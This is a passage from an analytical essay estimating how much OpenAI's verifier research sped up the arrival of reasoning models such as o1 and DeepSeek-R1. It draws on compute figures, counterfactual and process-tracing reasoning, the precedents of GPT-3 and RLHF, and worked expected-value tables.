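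Brown's story of the rival lab that redirected its research after o1 is more direct evidence because it describes people's reactions, not their later explanations, though it is secondhand and Brown doesn't name the company. Bob McGrew told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI had worked on reasoning for years, and that it then spread to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic "in a few months". That speed is easier to explain if those labs already had most of the ingredients and were waiting for evidence that combining them on a large scale would work than if they were still persuading themselves from published research.

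R1 then led everybody else to pursue reasoning models, as o1 had led the leading labs, and DeepSeek also described its method. It released the model's weights along with smaller models trained on about 800,000 examples, roughly three-quarters of which were reasoning examples. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9 percent on AIME, about three times GPT-4o's score. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired "almost all" of that year's reinforcement learning on language models in one way or another.

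### How much compute followed

The published figures are few and measure different things, but together they show when spending on reasoning rose.

| Date | Model | Published evidence of reasoning compute | Months since *Let's Verify Step by Step* | Months since o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-preview | Charts without units | 16 | 0 |
| December 2024 | o3-preview | A test with about 172 times as much thinking in its higher setting | 19 | 3 |
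| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5 percent of the base model's training | 20 | 4 |
| April 2025 | o3 | About 10 times the training compute of o1 | 23 | 7 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | Reinforcement learning on about the scale of pretraining | 26 | 10 |

DeepSeek's figures are the most detailed. R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, and R1 took about 80 more hours. Creating training examples brought the total to 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek earlier reported about 2.8 million GPU-hours for training V3, so teaching the model to reason added roughly 5 percent. The total excludes salaries, experiments on smaller models, and probably failed attempts.

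Amodei similarly wrote in his essay that every company was still spending little on this stage, and that going from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. DeepSeek didn't publish its cost until months later, and it falls within his range. So at the start of 2025, a lab could try reasoning models without an executive willing to take a big risk, because a convincing experiment cost less than many engineers earn in a year. Large budgets came after labs had seen their own models improve.

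The increase in test-time compute was obvious from the start. ARC Prize tested o3-preview on its puzzles in December 2024, when GPT-4o scored 5 percent and the low-compute version of o1 scored between 15 and 20. The new model scored 76 percent in its lower-compute setting and 88 percent in its higher one. The higher setting used 172 times as much compute to gain those 12 points, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase. Few customers would pay for that, but it showed that a lab could raise a model's score by using more compute.

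Everyday use of a reasoning model takes much less compute. The mathematics examples that DeepSeek used to train R1 average about 6,100 tokens, and the model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so writing one such solution takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations. Cobbe and colleagues' small system needed about as many, 4.8 × 10¹⁴ by the earlier estimate, to write and score 100 solutions to a grade-school word problem. An amount of test-time compute that looked extravagant in 2021 had become normal for a single answer, and it was now enough to solve competition problems.

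Training compute grew even faster. OpenAI said in April 2025 that o3 had used about ten times as much as o1, and xAI said three months later that Grok 4's reinforcement learning had reached the scale of pretraining. McGrew attributes this pace to the "overhang" of improvements that nobody has yet made to a new technique. He said a lab usually has to wait years for a new data center before it can pretrain a much larger model, but it can improve reasoning in six months with the chips it has. This would have encouraged labs to spend on reasoning regardless of what first drew their attention to it.

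Researchers also began to measure the returns more carefully. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (October 2025) reports experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, almost three times the total for R1. Accuracy followed an S-shaped curve as compute increased, and the researchers could predict the result of a 100,000-GPU-hour run from its early stages. This gave budget-holders the kind of forecast they had long had for pretraining, but several labs had already made their large investments by then.

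Reasoning training could not keep growing at that rate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI models, pointed out in May 2025 that compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every few months, while total training compute at the leading labs grew about fourfold a year. If a lab's reinforcement learning uses 5 percent as much compute as training the base model, as DeepSeek's did, a 20-fold increase makes the two equal. At a tenfold increase every four months, that takes a little over five months. After that, a lab can increase its reasoning compute quickly only by taking chips from other work or buying more.

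Test-time compute has its own limits. Brown told Latent.Space in June 2025 that OpenAI's models could think for about 15 minutes and that he wanted them to think for hours or days. Longer thinking raises the cost of each answer and slows research, because testing a model that thinks for three weeks takes at least three weeks. It also makes models harder to compare. According to Liu's notes in *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, Brown told Stanford students that a reasoning model's accuracy means little unless you know how much compute it used.

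The increase to explain is therefore mostly the one between o1-preview and Grok 4, when reinforcement learning grew from a small final stage of training to about half of the total in at least one model. Reasoning budgets in 2026 depend much more on how many chips each lab could buy, which no verifier paper would have changed. Any lab could read the case for checking and sampling in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, but none of OpenAI's competitors released a reasoning model in the 16 months between that paper and o1-preview. Four months after o1-preview, two Chinese labs had matched it on mathematics.

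## How to estimate what the verifier work changed

The release dates of other labs' reasoning models suggest that o1-preview, rather than the verifier papers, persuaded those labs to scale reasoning compute. But the dates don't show how much later the models would have arrived without the verifier research, because that depends on what would have replaced it. To estimate the delay, one has to specify which events to imagine never happened, then weigh evidence that comes mostly from people explaining their own success.

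### Two ways to remove the research

"What if the verifier work hadn't happened?" can mean two things. In a *no-research* world, nobody trains the verifiers. In a *no-publication* world, the researchers train the verifiers and learn the results but don't publish them.

OpenAI produced the 2021 and 2023 papers, so it would have lacked their findings only if the research had never been done. If Cobbe and colleagues had done the work but not published it, OpenAI's leaders would still have known the result, and the same people could still have gone on to build o1. OpenAI would have missed only what it later learned from outsiders who built on the work.

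| | No research | No publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Loses the results, the practice and the datasets | Loses only what outsiders would have added |
| Other labs | Lose the papers and datasets, and may see o1 later | Lose the papers and datasets, but see o1 at about the same time |

The other labs reacted to o1, so anything that delayed o1 would probably have delayed them too. Verifier research could therefore have influenced them a lot even if they never read any of it.

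A researcher choosing a project should compare what happened with what would have happened if the research had never been done. A researcher deciding whether to release finished results should instead compare it with what would have happened if the results had stayed unpublished. For the OpenAI papers, the second comparison gives a much smaller effect, because OpenAI was the company most likely to act on the results and already had them.

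Imagining a world without the verifier research also requires deciding what to do with the rest of the 2021 paper. The GSM8K problems and the forecast about larger models didn't require a verifier, so removing the whole paper would credit the verifier with their influence. A fairer test would keep both and remove only the verifiers.

The estimate also depends on what the twelve researchers would have done instead. If they had spent 2021 on prompting, OpenAI would have gained little in place of the verifier. If they had gone straight to training the generator with reinforcement learning, reasoning models might have come sooner.

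### When several causes would each have been enough

Suppose a lab will fund a reasoning project as soon as it sees one convincing result. A verifier paper appears in January, a prompting paper in April and a competitor's product the following January. The lab funds the project when the verifier paper appears. Without that paper, it would have funded the project three months later, when the prompting paper appeared. Without only the prompting paper, the funding date would not have changed. Without either paper, the lab would have waited a year for the product.

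Removing one of the two papers makes a difference of three months and removing the other makes none, but removing both makes a difference of twelve months. Someone who removed only one paper at a time would conclude that published research had hardly mattered. This is the usual result of overdetermination, so the verifier papers could have had little counterfactual influence even if all the research on longer thinking, taken together, had a lot.

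Causes that work only in combination produce the opposite error. A commenter on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) gave the example of two founders who would not have started their company without each other. Each founder's counterfactual impact is the whole company, so their impacts add up to twice what they achieved. Verifier results and strong base models may have combined in this way, since neither alone would have produced o1.

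Whether a lab's decision was overdetermined also depends on how much evidence the lab needs before it acts. The research director from the earlier sections went from 30 percent confidence in scaling reasoning compute to 79 percent by mid-2023. Without the verifier papers, she would have reached only 56 percent. The table shows when she would fund a first experiment for different confidence thresholds.

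| Confidence she requires | With the verifier papers | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Before October 2021 | Before October 2021 |
| 40% | October 2021 | During 2022 |
| 65% | During 2022 | Not by mid-2023 |
| 90% | Not by mid-2023 | Not by mid-2023 |

The papers make a difference only in the middle two rows. OpenAI was probably closer to the first row. Noam Brown's team first let a model think for longer as a baseline, which takes few enough resources to try without much confidence. The later decision to spend heavily required more confidence, but by then the team had its own experimental results, which would have raised the director's confidence above 90 percent with or without the verifier papers.

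### Hoops and smoking guns

Political scientists often have to explain a single decision that had several possible causes. One of their methods is *process tracing*, which Collier, in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines as the systematic examination of evidence that can help decide between hypotheses. He describes four tests, using categories from the political scientist Stephen Van Evera:

- A *hoop test* is one that a hypothesis must pass to survive, though passing doesn't prove it.
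- A *smoking-gun test* strongly supports a hypothesis that passes, but failing does little damage.
- A *straw-in-the-wind test* shifts the balance slightly either way.
- A *doubly decisive test* confirms one hypothesis and eliminates the others.

Collier illustrates the tests with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story about the death of a racehorse's trainer. Someone drugged a stable boy with opium hidden in his curried mutton. The meal came from the trainer's household, which is smoking-gun evidence that the plot began there. A suspect named Simpson passes a hoop test because he was carrying a possible murder weapon, but this doesn't show that he used it.

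Bennett notes in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* that the framework draws informally on Bayesian logic. The table makes that logic explicit with invented probabilities for someone who starts 30 percent confident in a hypothesis.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true | Chance if it is false | Confidence after passing | Confidence after failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
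| Straw in the wind | 60% | 50% | 34% | 26% |
| Hoop | 98% | 70% | 38% | 3% |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 90% | 26% |
| Doubly decisive | 98% | 1% | 98% | 1% |

If verifier results led OpenAI to scale reasoning compute, the company's leaders must have known the results before they committed. They did, since several gave feedback on the 2021 announcement. But they also knew about GPT-f and could have read Google's papers on prompting, so passing this hoop test adds little support for the claim. The 2024 studies fail the test for OpenAI because they came after its decision.

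The clearest evidence would be a planning document from 2021 or 2022 in which somebody asked for more chips because of the verifier's 30-fold gain. No such document is public, but OpenAI doesn't publish its plans. If an outsider would have only a 1 in 20 chance of seeing such a document, then under the table's assumptions, not having seen one should lower one's confidence only from 30 percent to 29.8 percent. If OpenAI did publish its plans, confidence should fall to 26 percent.

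Even that document would not show whether the lab would have made the same decision without the verifier work. Bennett writes that a smoking-gun test affirms a hypothesis but does not exclude other explanations, and the next page of the same plan might contain an equally good argument based on GPT-f. Holmes can solve a murder by elimination because one blow killed the trainer, but a lab can have several sufficient reasons for a decision, so finding one doesn't rule out the others.

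Collier also warns that the same evidence can count as a weak or a strong test, depending on the investigator's assumptions. Łukasz Kaiser's story about the GSM8K forecast is better treated as a straw in the wind, because the forecast can't explain when OpenAI committed. Someone who thinks Kaiser would mention only what had mattered could treat the same story as a smoking gun.

Participants' testimony is most useful when it includes details the speaker had no reason to invent, such as Brown's admission that he misjudged the timing. Participants couldn't observe what would have happened without the verifier work, so their testimony is least useful on that question. Asking Hunter Lightman what he would have worked on in 2022 without the earlier verifier would probably still reveal more than asking him what inspired o1.

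Citations are even weaker evidence. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, the management scholar Michaël Bikard calls the allocation of credit for a new idea a social construct, which citations make visible. That credit can have little to do with what caused the work. Only the first of DeepSeek's two papers on R1 credits o1 in its introduction, although the project's history was the same for both.

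### Whether someone else would have found it

If several groups make a discovery independently, removing one of them should delay it only until the next group succeeds. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that such cases suggest discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators turn to the problem. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his stronger hypothesis that all discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning discoveries made independently more than once, so those made only once need a special explanation. It also gives the example of Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished. Other scientists later made them again, so his case is a real example of what happens when discoveries are not published.

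Most research is less replaceable than this suggests. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to measure how often two groups have the same idea at once. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said somebody had already anticipated their current project, which implies a risk of about 2.5 percent over a whole project. A study of protein structures found overlapping work on 2.9 percent of them.

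If the yearly chance of rediscovery is 2 to 3 percent, the chance that nobody publishes the idea within 20 years is 54 to 67 percent. Clancy suggests that important ideas attract more researchers, and that a yearly chance of 10 percent would reduce this figure to 12 percent. The average wait would still be ten years.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, give a reason not to apply such averages to a popular problem. They selected 12,564 influential papers that had largely displaced an earlier work, meaning that later researchers tended to cite the new paper without the old one. They treated papers that displaced the same work as multiple discoveries. Merton's mathematical model predicts that the number of discoveries per problem will cluster around an average, but Li and colleagues found a long tail, in which a few problems attract far more discoverers than most.

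They define independent discovery loosely. For example, they credit the structure of DNA to Watson and Crick and separately to Franklin and Gosling, although Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data. They also concede that funding and collaboration affect when breakthroughs happen, and timing is what matters here.

People have argued for a century over how similar two ideas must be to count as one. Bikard (2020), in *Idea twins*, avoids some of this dispute by looking for pairs of papers that other scientists regularly cite together for the same discovery, and found 10,927 of them. By that standard, majority voting and a trained verifier are different ideas. But influence by result requires less similarity, because a substitute only has to show the person with the budget that extra thinking is worth paying for, and majority voting showed that too.

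By this count, substitutes for the verifier paper were common. In the 13 months after it appeared, at least six other studies, from chain-of-thought prompting to DeepMind's work on step labels, gave labs similar reasons to use more compute for reasoning. That is about one study every two months. They weren't fully independent, because several used GSM8K and the Google papers shared authors. If only a third of them would have appeared on time and been convincing without the verifier paper, the average wait for a substitute would have been between six and seven months.

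Another way to test replaceability is to see whether other labs can find an unpublished method themselves. OpenAI kept o1's training method secret, but it was easy to rediscover once everyone knew the result was possible. DeepSeek and Moonshot soon matched o1 on mathematics and arrived at similar methods.

However, even if someone else would soon have found the same result, it might not have led to the same decision. Clancy thinks ideas are most fragile when their importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people pursue them. Many groups showed that a language model benefits from more thinking, but only OpenAI is known to have bet heavily on it before o1. If a verifier result persuaded one influential person there to make that bet, a similar result at Google might not have had the same effect, however soon it appeared.

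### What GPT-3 did to its followers

The closest precedent is Ben Cottier's study, for the think tank Rethink Priorities, of how other developers acquired models like GPT-3 after OpenAI published it in May 2020. DeepMind trained a better model, Gopher, within seven months, and Meta completed the first successful deliberate replication after about two years.

Those intervals don't show what GPT-3 caused, because DeepMind might have trained Gopher anyway. Cottier therefore estimated how much sooner DeepMind and Google scaled up their language models because they knew GPT-3 existed. His best guess was six months, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1 to 18 months. He could not tell how much of the speedup came from inside knowledge, the publication or the excitement afterwards, so his estimate does not separate the effect of doing the research from the effect of publishing it.

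Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told him that colleagues had begun scaling up language models before GPT-3 came out but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". A partial cause usually looks like this to the people involved. Irving's colleagues already had a reason to do the work, and the rival lab's result made it easier to win their organization's support.

Cottier also asked when experts would otherwise have expected a model as large as GPT-3. He combined three answers:

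| Basis for the estimate | How early GPT-3 was | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average trend in training compute | 25 months | 30% |
| The same trend, allowing for unusually large models | 2 months | 50% |
| Comment from a researcher at a safety lab | 12 months | 20% |
| Weighted average | 11 months | |

The first two methods gave results almost two years apart, which the average doesn't show. Cottier gave the most weight to the lowest figure because he thought its method came closer to what he wanted to measure, although he considered it less rigorous. Estimates of what verifier research changed have the same weakness and are based on even less data.

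GPT-3 is a better precedent for o1-preview than for a verifier paper. Public excitement about GPT-3 rose sharply when people began sharing what they had done with the model, not when the paper appeared. A paper about word problems gave readers nothing comparable to try. If knowledge of a finished model sped up its followers by about six months, a verifier paper alone would probably have sped them up much less.

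### The argument over RLHF

Paul Christiano faced a similar question about his own work. From 2017 to 2020 he helped OpenAI develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. He hoped this work would lead to better alignment methods, but OpenAI later used RLHF in ChatGPT, and critics said the work had accelerated AI development.

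Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is about four days. He argued that other people would have had more and more reason to develop RLHF themselves. He also thought safety research should usually account for a small part of total progress, because few people do it and they aren't trying to speed things up.

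Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the post appeared, replied that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and that RLHF deserved most of the credit. He denied that others were about to develop RLHF, since no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which employed many of the same people.

Christiano answered that ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was free and easy to use, and that training on examples of good dialogue would have had a similar effect. He said people had underestimated language models, and GPT-4 would probably have corrected that a few months later. He thought Habryka should ask how much earlier the investment happened instead of counting all of it as new. He also objected that giving similar credit to GPT-3, Google's decisions and every other plausible cause would add up to far more than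 the actual investment.

Their estimates moved closer once they agreed on what to measure. Habryka put total AI investment at 200 to 500 billion dollars, which made 10 billion an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano thought an increase of that size could bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, and that the release of ChatGPT had brought it forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the extra money would go more directly toward advanced AI than most investment does.

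Habryka later found what looked like a test of the substitute, the next-best technique. Microsoft had apparently used it for its Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly that he considered it unfit to sell. Other commenters replied that Microsoft had simply trained the chatbot poorly. A comparable test for verifiers favors the substitute, because DeepSeek matched o1 using answer keys and test programs.

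In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, another critic argued that if others would have done the work anyway, its effect must have been neutral. Christiano rejected this, saying that in most of science and engineering, doing things sooner is "the main kind of effect that anything has". The verifier papers could likewise have had an effect by producing their results sooner, even if those results were certain to appear eventually.

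### Attention as a hazard

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) studies the risks of spreading true information. The forum post *Types of information hazards* collects Bostrom's definitions. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws attention to ideas or data that people already have.

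If the verifier papers accelerated AI by changing what labs believed, they were mainly an attention hazard. Cobbe and colleagues reported a memorable number for the familiar idea of ranking candidate answers. Someone assessing the paper before publication might have found nothing dangerous in it, because each of its ideas was already public.

OpenAI's charts for o1 were a stronger case. They gave away very little data but told every rival where to look.

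### The tests applied to each body of work

The table brings the evidence together. "Rivals" means the labs that released reasoning models after o1-preview.

| Work | Timing | Testimony | Available substitutes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K verifiers, October 2021 | About two years before OpenAI committed and three before its rivals did | Kaiser recalls the forecast about larger models, not the verifier's gain | GPT-f and game programs before it; prompting, voting and *STaR* within about a year | May have helped start OpenAI's experiments; little sign of a direct effect on rivals |
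| PRM800K, May 2023 | About six months before OpenAI committed | Lightman credits a later experiment; DeepSeek tried step-level verifiers and dropped them | Majority voting, rewards for final answers and OpenAI's own experiment | Small effect on OpenAI's spending; more effect on what outsiders tried after o1 |
| Test-time scaling studies, July and August 2024 | After OpenAI committed and weeks before o1-preview | Jack Rae of Google credits earlier reinforcement learning | o1-preview | No effect on OpenAI's decision; perhaps a few weeks at Google |

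The GSM8K verifiers are the most likely to have had a large effect because they came early, when OpenAI had less other evidence. Their effect is also the hardest to detect, since the people who started the first experiments have had more time to forget why they did. PRM800K came at a better time to influence the large investment, but another experiment was much more relevant to that decision.

### A worked estimate

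The expected speed-up is the chance that the decision depended on the work, multiplied by the delay until another result would have served:

expected speed-up = *p* × *d*

If we guess, for illustration, that *p* is 20 percent and *d* is 6 months, the expected effect is 1.2 months. This averages an 80 percent chance of no effect and a 20 percent chance of a six-month effect, so 1.2 months is not itself a likely outcome.

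| | *d* = 2 months | *d* = 6 months | *d* = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 5% | 0.1 months | 0.3 months | 0.6 months |
| *p* = 20% | 0.4 months | 1.2 months | 2.4 months |
| *p* = 50% | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |

If the verifier research had never been done, reasonable central values for OpenAI are a probability of 20 percent and a wait of six months. The insiders did not mention the verifier papers, which suggested a probability between 14 and 35 percent. The rate at which similar results appeared in 2022 gave a wait of a little over six months.

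Other labs need two terms, one for the direct influence of the papers and one for any delay they would have inherited from o1:

followers' speed-up = *f* × OpenAI's speed-up + *p′* × *d′*

Here *f* is the share of a delay to o1 that would have passed on to the other labs. Suppose *f* is 80 percent, because a lab such as DeepSeek might have succeeded without waiting for OpenAI. Suppose also a 10 percent chance (*p′*) that reading the papers helped the other labs respond two months (*d′*) faster. Their expected speed-up is then 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 2, or about 1.2 months. If OpenAI had done the research but kept it private, the first term would be zero, leaving a speed-up of 0.2 months, or about six days.

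| Scenario | OpenAI, no research | Other labs, no research | Other labs, no publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: *p* = 5%, *d* = 2; *p′* = 2%, *d′* = 1 | 0.1 months | 0.1 months | Less than a day |
| Central: *p* = 20%, *d* = 6; *p′* = 10%, *d′* = 2 | 1.2 months | 1.2 months | 0.2 months |
| High: *p* = 40%, *d* = 12; *p′* = 20%, *d′* = 4 | 4.8 months | 4.6 months | 0.8 months |

The estimates for OpenAI differ by a factor of almost 50 between the low and high scenarios, and the public evidence doesn't rule out either. But in all three scenarios, doing the research had a different effect from publishing it, because rivals responded to o1 far more than to the papers.

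Multiplying two averages can understate the effect. If OpenAI's decision depended on verifiers, the substitutes were probably poor, so the delay without verifiers would have been longer than usual. Suppose the 20 percent consists of a 15 percent chance of a four-month delay and a 5 percent chance of a two-year delay. The expected speed-up is then 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 24, or 1.8 months.

Starting later can also delay the finish by less time, or not at all. Brown believes longer thinking works only with a strong enough base model, and GPT-4 finished training in about August 2022. If verifier results had let a team prepare its experiments by March 2022, it might have had to wait five months for the model. A six-month delay to the preparations would then have delayed the experiment by only one month.

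Labs that start later may also catch up. Christiano argued that holding back RLHF would have slowed AI at first, then sped it up once people realized what models could do. A lab that discovered the value of reasoning compute in 2025 would have had more chips and better base models than OpenAI had in 2023. It could have scaled faster, so a delay of several months in the first investment might have shrunk to a few weeks by 2026.

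### The case for a larger effect

The best argument for a larger effect is that the verifier work brought together people who later led the o1 project and gave them practice in sampling and marking solutions on a large scale. A similar paper from Google would have given OpenAI the result but not the team. If assembling that team would have taken another year, *d* should be 12 months, not 6.

The 2021 paper also supplied GSM8K, which many of its apparent substitutes used. Google's researchers could show that prompting and voting rivaled OpenAI's best verifier partly because OpenAI had given them a common test. Without it, they would have had to use other problems or write their own, and their results might have been harder to compare and less persuasive. If the 2021 paper had not existed, these substitutes could therefore have come later.

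A third possibility is that the verifier work gave its team credibility inside OpenAI. In 2021, most people at the company were working on larger models. A group that could show its managers a gain equal to making a model 30 times larger had a good argument for keeping its staff and chips, even if nobody planned to sell a verifier. A published success may also have made the leadership more patient with early setbacks. People rarely mention this kind of support in later interviews, because they remember the breakthrough more clearly than the budget decisions that kept a small team going.

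These arguments could justify a *p* of 40 percent and a *d* of 12 months, which multiply to almost five months. But only the third supports the claim that verifier results changed beliefs. The other two describe influence through people and a dataset, both of which OpenAI could have had without training a verifier. They belong in an estimate of the whole project's effect, but not in a test of whether its results changed beliefs.

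### The case for a smaller effect

Bob McGrew's recollections and GPT-f suggest that OpenAI was interested in longer thinking before the verifier paper. Without that paper, an organization that already intended to pursue reasoning would have found some other first experiment to run. The later experiment that persuaded OpenAI to commit would have been impressive even if nobody had published a verifier.

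The effect could be negative. Lightman's team put a lot of work into recruiting labelers and choosing solutions for them to check. Without the verifier research, some of that effort might have gone into training a model to think for longer, which is what eventually worked. A 10 percent chance that verifiers slowed OpenAI down by three months would lower the central estimate from 1.2 months to 0.9.

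Rivals may also have lost time trying step-level verifiers and tree search. If they got those ideas from the verifier papers, publishing the papers may have delayed some labs instead of speeding them up.
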